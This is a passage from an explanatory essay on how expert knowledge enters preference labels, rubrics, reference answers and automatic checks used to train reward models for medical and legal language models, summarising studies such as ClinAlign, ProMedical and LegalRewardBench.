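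The choice also cannot show that both answers are bad. If both recommend a dangerous dose, the clinician still has to pick one, and preference-based fine-tuning will raise that answer's probability relative to the other's. A mistake the clinician overlooks affects neither the choice nor the scores. Accuracy was among the criteria on which clinicians agreed least, so they probably did overlook some mistakes.

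The researchers tested what drove the choices by trying to predict them from different groups of features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features don't help at all and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness together gave 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588. Refusals and advice to seek further care gave a value close to 0. All the features together gave 0.731, so the two main groups overlap considerably. Clear and complete answers tended to be the ones that clinicians considered accurate and safe.

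Length, clarity and completeness accounted for 66% of the explained preference in urology, 58% in surgery and 54% in internal medicine. These shares come from comparing the separate fits, so they do not measure how much each group of features caused the choices.

Elhassan and colleagues also reversed the choice whenever a clinician had picked an answer he scored lower on harmlessness or accuracy, then recalculated the ranking. Several more cautious models moved up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. Only a few percent of choices contradicted the scores, so the ranking probably changed because many models were close together. The correction adds no information about pairs that the clinician scored equally, and they did not tune a model on the corrected choices.

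### Qualities that an accuracy score misses

Clinicians may have good reasons to value what Elhassan and colleagues call surface features. Completeness is partly a matter of substance. For example, an answer may accurately say not to combine simvastatin with clarithromycin, but if it omits the advice to ask the prescriber about an alternative, the patient may go without treatment. Clarity also matters to safety if the patient has to follow the instructions.

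*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) compares several ways to adapt a model, using more than 8,000 infertility treatment records. One was supervised fine-tuning, and another added group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and favours those that score above the group's average. The GRPO model had the highest average accuracy, at 77.1%, and chose the correct treatment strategy 2.7 percentage points more often than the model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. But clinicians preferred the supervised model when they judged diagnostic accuracy, the clarity of the reasoning and whether the treatment was feasible.

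The clinicians may still have been right. Treatment records show what doctors decided, which may not have been the best decision, so an answer that differs from the record may still be reasonable. The GRPO model's average macro F1 score, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, was only 50.6%. A model can therefore become more accurate on common cases and remain weak on unusual ones, where a clinician may most want to follow its reasoning.

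The clinicians might also have mistaken clear reasoning for correct reasoning. Their overall preference for one answer doesn't show which explanation is right. Expert labelers can correct errors that come from ignorance, but they may still prefer polished answers, as non-experts do, and they have to spend time on every pair of answers.

### Rubrics that physicians write or correct

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or model uses to score an answer point by point. For the simvastatin question, a pharmacist might require the answer to warn against taking the two drugs together and to suggest asking the prescriber about an alternative. Someone with no knowledge of pharmacology could then check whether the answer contains the warning. The expert writes the rubric once per question, and the developer can use it to score any number of answers.

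In ClinAlign, GPT-5.1 saw both answers to each question and which one most of the three physicians preferred, then drafted 7 to 20 criteria. A physician flagged mistakes and omissions, and a second physician checked the changes. They accepted 75% of the rubrics after one round, and none needed more than three. The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000 at $24 an hour. That is about five and a half minutes per question, shared between at least two physicians, so they can't have researched many difficult points.

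Lyu and colleagues then used GRPO to tune Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The reward was a larger Qwen model's score for each answer against the rubric. The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by other physicians. The last two columns of the table come from a separate medical test, LLMEval-Med.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench, hard questions | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
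|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Edited by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Generated from 119 general principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

The second and third rows are unusually informative because they use the same questions, starting model and training method. Physicians' edits raised the overall score by 4.1 points and medical reasoning by 6.9, but lowered safety and ethics by 3.6. Most of the improvement on hard questions came from the drafts alone, but the drafts also drew on physicians' knowledge because GPT-5.1 was told which answer the physicians preferred.

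The general principles may be a less labour-intensive way to use that knowledge. Physicians helped draw them from the edited rubrics and sorted them by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. For each new question, GPT-5.1 then selected the relevant principles and turned them into criteria. In these tests, the resulting rubrics worked about as well as those the physicians had edited themselves.

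Some of the gain probably has little to do with medicine. Tuning on the physician-edited medical rubrics also raised the model's creative writing score on a general test from 13.2 to 55.3, so it must have learned broader habits of organising answers and following instructions. The draft rubrics were also additive, meaning an answer earned points for what it included. A long answer can meet many criteria and still contain a false claim that none of them mentions.

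The experiment did not include a model tuned only on the physicians' choices, so it cannot show whether rubrics work better than expert votes. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the rubrics following instructions written by experts. Physicians corrected the drafts in batches of 500, and the corrected rubrics became examples for the next batch. The researchers report that 96.4% of the rubrics eventually passed expert review. GPT-4.1 judged answers against the rubrics and agreed with experts 93.2% of the time.

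Each rubric has three parts. "Proficiency" covers the essential points, with weights that add up to one. "Excellence" gives a bonus for qualities such as empathy. "Safety" lists violations, such as dangerous advice. The reward has this form:

reward = min(proficiency + α × bonus, 1 + m) − λ × number of violations

Here α sets the value of each bonus point, m limits how much the bonus can add to a perfect proficiency score, and λ is at least 1 + m. An answer with a violation therefore scores zero or less, and any other answer scores zero or more. If the pharmacist had listed "advises taking both drugs a few hours apart" as a violation, neat headings could not have raised the long simvastatin answer's score above zero, although they might have with an ordinary sum of points.

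Geng and colleagues trained a reward model to judge each rubric criterion separately and used it to tune Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The tuned model scored 53.6 on HealthBench, compared with 46.3 for a model whose reward came from UltraMedical, a dataset of overall preferences between medical answers. On the researchers' own test, the scores were 76.4 and 69.5. This is evidence that rubrics work better than overall preferences, but the two rewards also came from different data, which could explain some of the gap.

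Two other rubric methods scored only slightly higher than UltraMedical on HealthBench, at 46.3 and 47.4. According to Lyu and colleagues, one generates its rubrics automatically and the other is not based on physicians' practical experience. Physicians' corrections may therefore have helped ProMedical more than rubrics did, though ProMedical also differs from the two methods in its safety rule and reward model.

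When Geng and colleagues held the questions fixed, the advantage was smaller. They relabeled UltraMedical's pairs with their rubrics and trained on the new labels, which raised the score on that dataset's test from 80.5 to 81.9, or to 83.6 when they trained separately on each criterion. The paper's headline gain of 22.3% in accuracy appears to be in how well the reward model judges answers, not in the tuned model's answers, which are what a patient would see.

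Rubrics reduce how much polished writing raises the reward, and they let experts correct a mistaken criterion before training. They miss errors that nobody anticipated. They also depend on the model that applies them, which in ClinAlign matched a stronger judge on only 87.6% of individual criteria. Experts are still needed to write or check the rubrics, and ProMedical acknowledges that its approach is harder to apply where medical guidelines are ambiguous.

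### Preference pairs from reference answers

In law, expertise can also come from reference answers, because many questions already have one in a statute, a court record or an exam key. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such answers to build 1,331 pairs for testing reward models on Chinese law, with tasks ranging from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. About 30 models wrote candidate answers, and annotators with legal knowledge derived rubrics from the reference answers. Simple rules or Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the candidates. The researchers paired candidates with clearly different scores and kept only the pairs on which one of five law master's students agreed with the automatic preference.

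General language models, prompted to act as legal judges, were best at choosing the better answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 86.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 83.7%. The best model trained as a reward model reached 78.3%. LegalOne-8B, a language model specialised in law, reached 74.7%, slightly below the general Qwen3-8B at 75.7%. Being able to answer legal questions evidently does not guarantee that a model can judge other models' answers well.

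Huang and colleagues also trained their own legal reward models on about 39,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5.2 scored six answers to each question against the reference answer, and they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The table compares this training with showing an untrained judge the reference answer.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted as a judge | 75.7% | 65.8% |
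| Prompted, with the reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Trained to give each answer a score | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Trained to write a verdict on the pair | 79.0% | 70.8% |

Legal training helped the weaker model by 5 to 7 points, but its effect on the stronger one ranged from a loss of nearly 3 points to a gain of about 3. The reference answer helped both. It also raised Qwen3-14B from 77.8% to 86.1%, almost level with Claude Opus 4.7 without it. A judge that lacks knowledge can therefore make up much of the difference when given the answer. This is encouraging for human non-experts too, although nobody tested them here. The gains from the reference answer may be somewhat inflated, because the rubrics used to determine the correct labels came from the same answers.

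Telling a model to write its own rubric before judging was much less useful. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell slightly, and Kimi-K2.5's fell by nearly nine points. The researchers suspect that these rubrics emphasise general virtues, such as clarity and completeness, and miss the specific legal issue. This suggests that the expert knowledge in a rubric matters more than its format.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with legal training on a narrower task. Its benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench, starts from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage. Models wrote answers from sets of passages that sometimes lacked the supporting one, and another model judged whether each answer was correct, complete and faithful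 to the passages. If the supporting passage was missing, the preferred answer was a refusal.

A small amount of expert work produced 1,220 pairs from these 100 questions. However, the preferred and rejected answers differed systematically in length, and a model can learn to choose by length instead of legal correctness. After the researchers balanced the lengths and added general pairs, accuracy at choosing the better answer rose by up to 25.6 points over the untrained model. Part of the improvement carried over to questions about American housing law.

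Reference answers help with errors that come from not knowing the main point. They do not cover everything else an answer says, and the model can still learn the wrong lesson from accidental features of the answer pairs. Experts have to write the references and update them when the law changes. References also help less where many good answers exist. For example, Kimi-K2.5 did worse at judging legal drafting with a reference answer (66.5%) than without one (71.8%).

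### Models in place of expert labelers

If a model already has the relevant specialist knowledge, a developer might use it as the labeler instead of human experts, but early tests of this were discouraging. In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4's judgments often differed from those of dietitians and psychologists. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 labeling tasks from finance, law and biomedicine for which experts had agreed on the correct labels. Four models that did not reason at length, including GPT-4o, had average accuracies between 64% and 69%.

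Accuracy varied widely even within one field, from 84–87% on one legal dataset to 43–47% on another. Asking the models to think step by step lowered the average accuracy of all four. Letting three models discuss their labels helped, though one of them rarely changed its labels, whether or not they were right. The tasks involved assigning categories rather than comparing answers, so they are an imperfect guide to preference labeling.

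These results are out of date. On the Chinese legal pairs, GPT-4o chose correctly 74.6% of the time, 12 points less than Claude Opus 4.7. When people independently rechecked a sample of the pairs, they agreed with each other 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. The best model is about as consistent with the labels as people are with one another. This does not show that it is better than a lawyer, because Huang and colleagues discarded every pair on which the human checker and the automatic preference disagreed, and those may have been the hardest.

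Medical safety seems harder for model judges. On the ProMedical test, where physicians set the correct labels, GPT-5 chose the better answer in 92% of comparisons about essential medical content but in only 77% of those about safety. It found 74% of the safety violations, while ProMedical's much smaller reward model found 87%. There were only 230 safety comparisons, and the company that built the reward model also designed the test.

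A model judge can remove many careless errors because it does not tire or skip the reading. It can still make the same mistakes as the model it is judging, especially if both learned from similar text. Bias towards its own writing may be a smaller problem, since the judges that Huang and colleagues examined chose their own answers less often than they should have according to the correct labels. Developers still need experts to test the judge in each field, because a judge can score well on average and still be weak on safety.

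### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, no one has to judge the quality of a model's answer, because a program can compare it with a known result and use the outcome as the reward. Huang and colleagues used such rules to score candidate answers on three of their 41 legal tasks. When a model predicted a prison sentence, for example, they started at 100 points and subtracted one for each month of difference from the court's sentence, regardless of how authoritative the answer sounded.

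Automatic scoring removes both careless labeling and labelers' shared preference for polished answers, but the scoring rule may measure the wrong thing. A prediction of 18 months where the court imposed six months earns 88 points, the same as a prediction of 21 years where the court imposed 20. When models recited statutes, the program measured how much of the official text they reproduced in the right order. A recitation that left out the word "not" would lose very few points, although it would reverse the meaning of the law.

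A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. Huang and colleagues asked for the analysis as well as the answer because mistakes often appear only in the analysis. Incomplete checks can also miss errors, as the two easy tests did in the earlier programming experiment.

Automatic checks still depend on expertise, but experts supply it before training begins, in the answer key or the tests. For example, a program could check a model's yes-or-no answer on whether simvastatin can be taken with clarithromycin against a reference work. It could not use the same entry to decide whether a particular patient should pause the statin or take a different antibiotic. To reward good advice on that choice, a developer still needs someone who can judge it.
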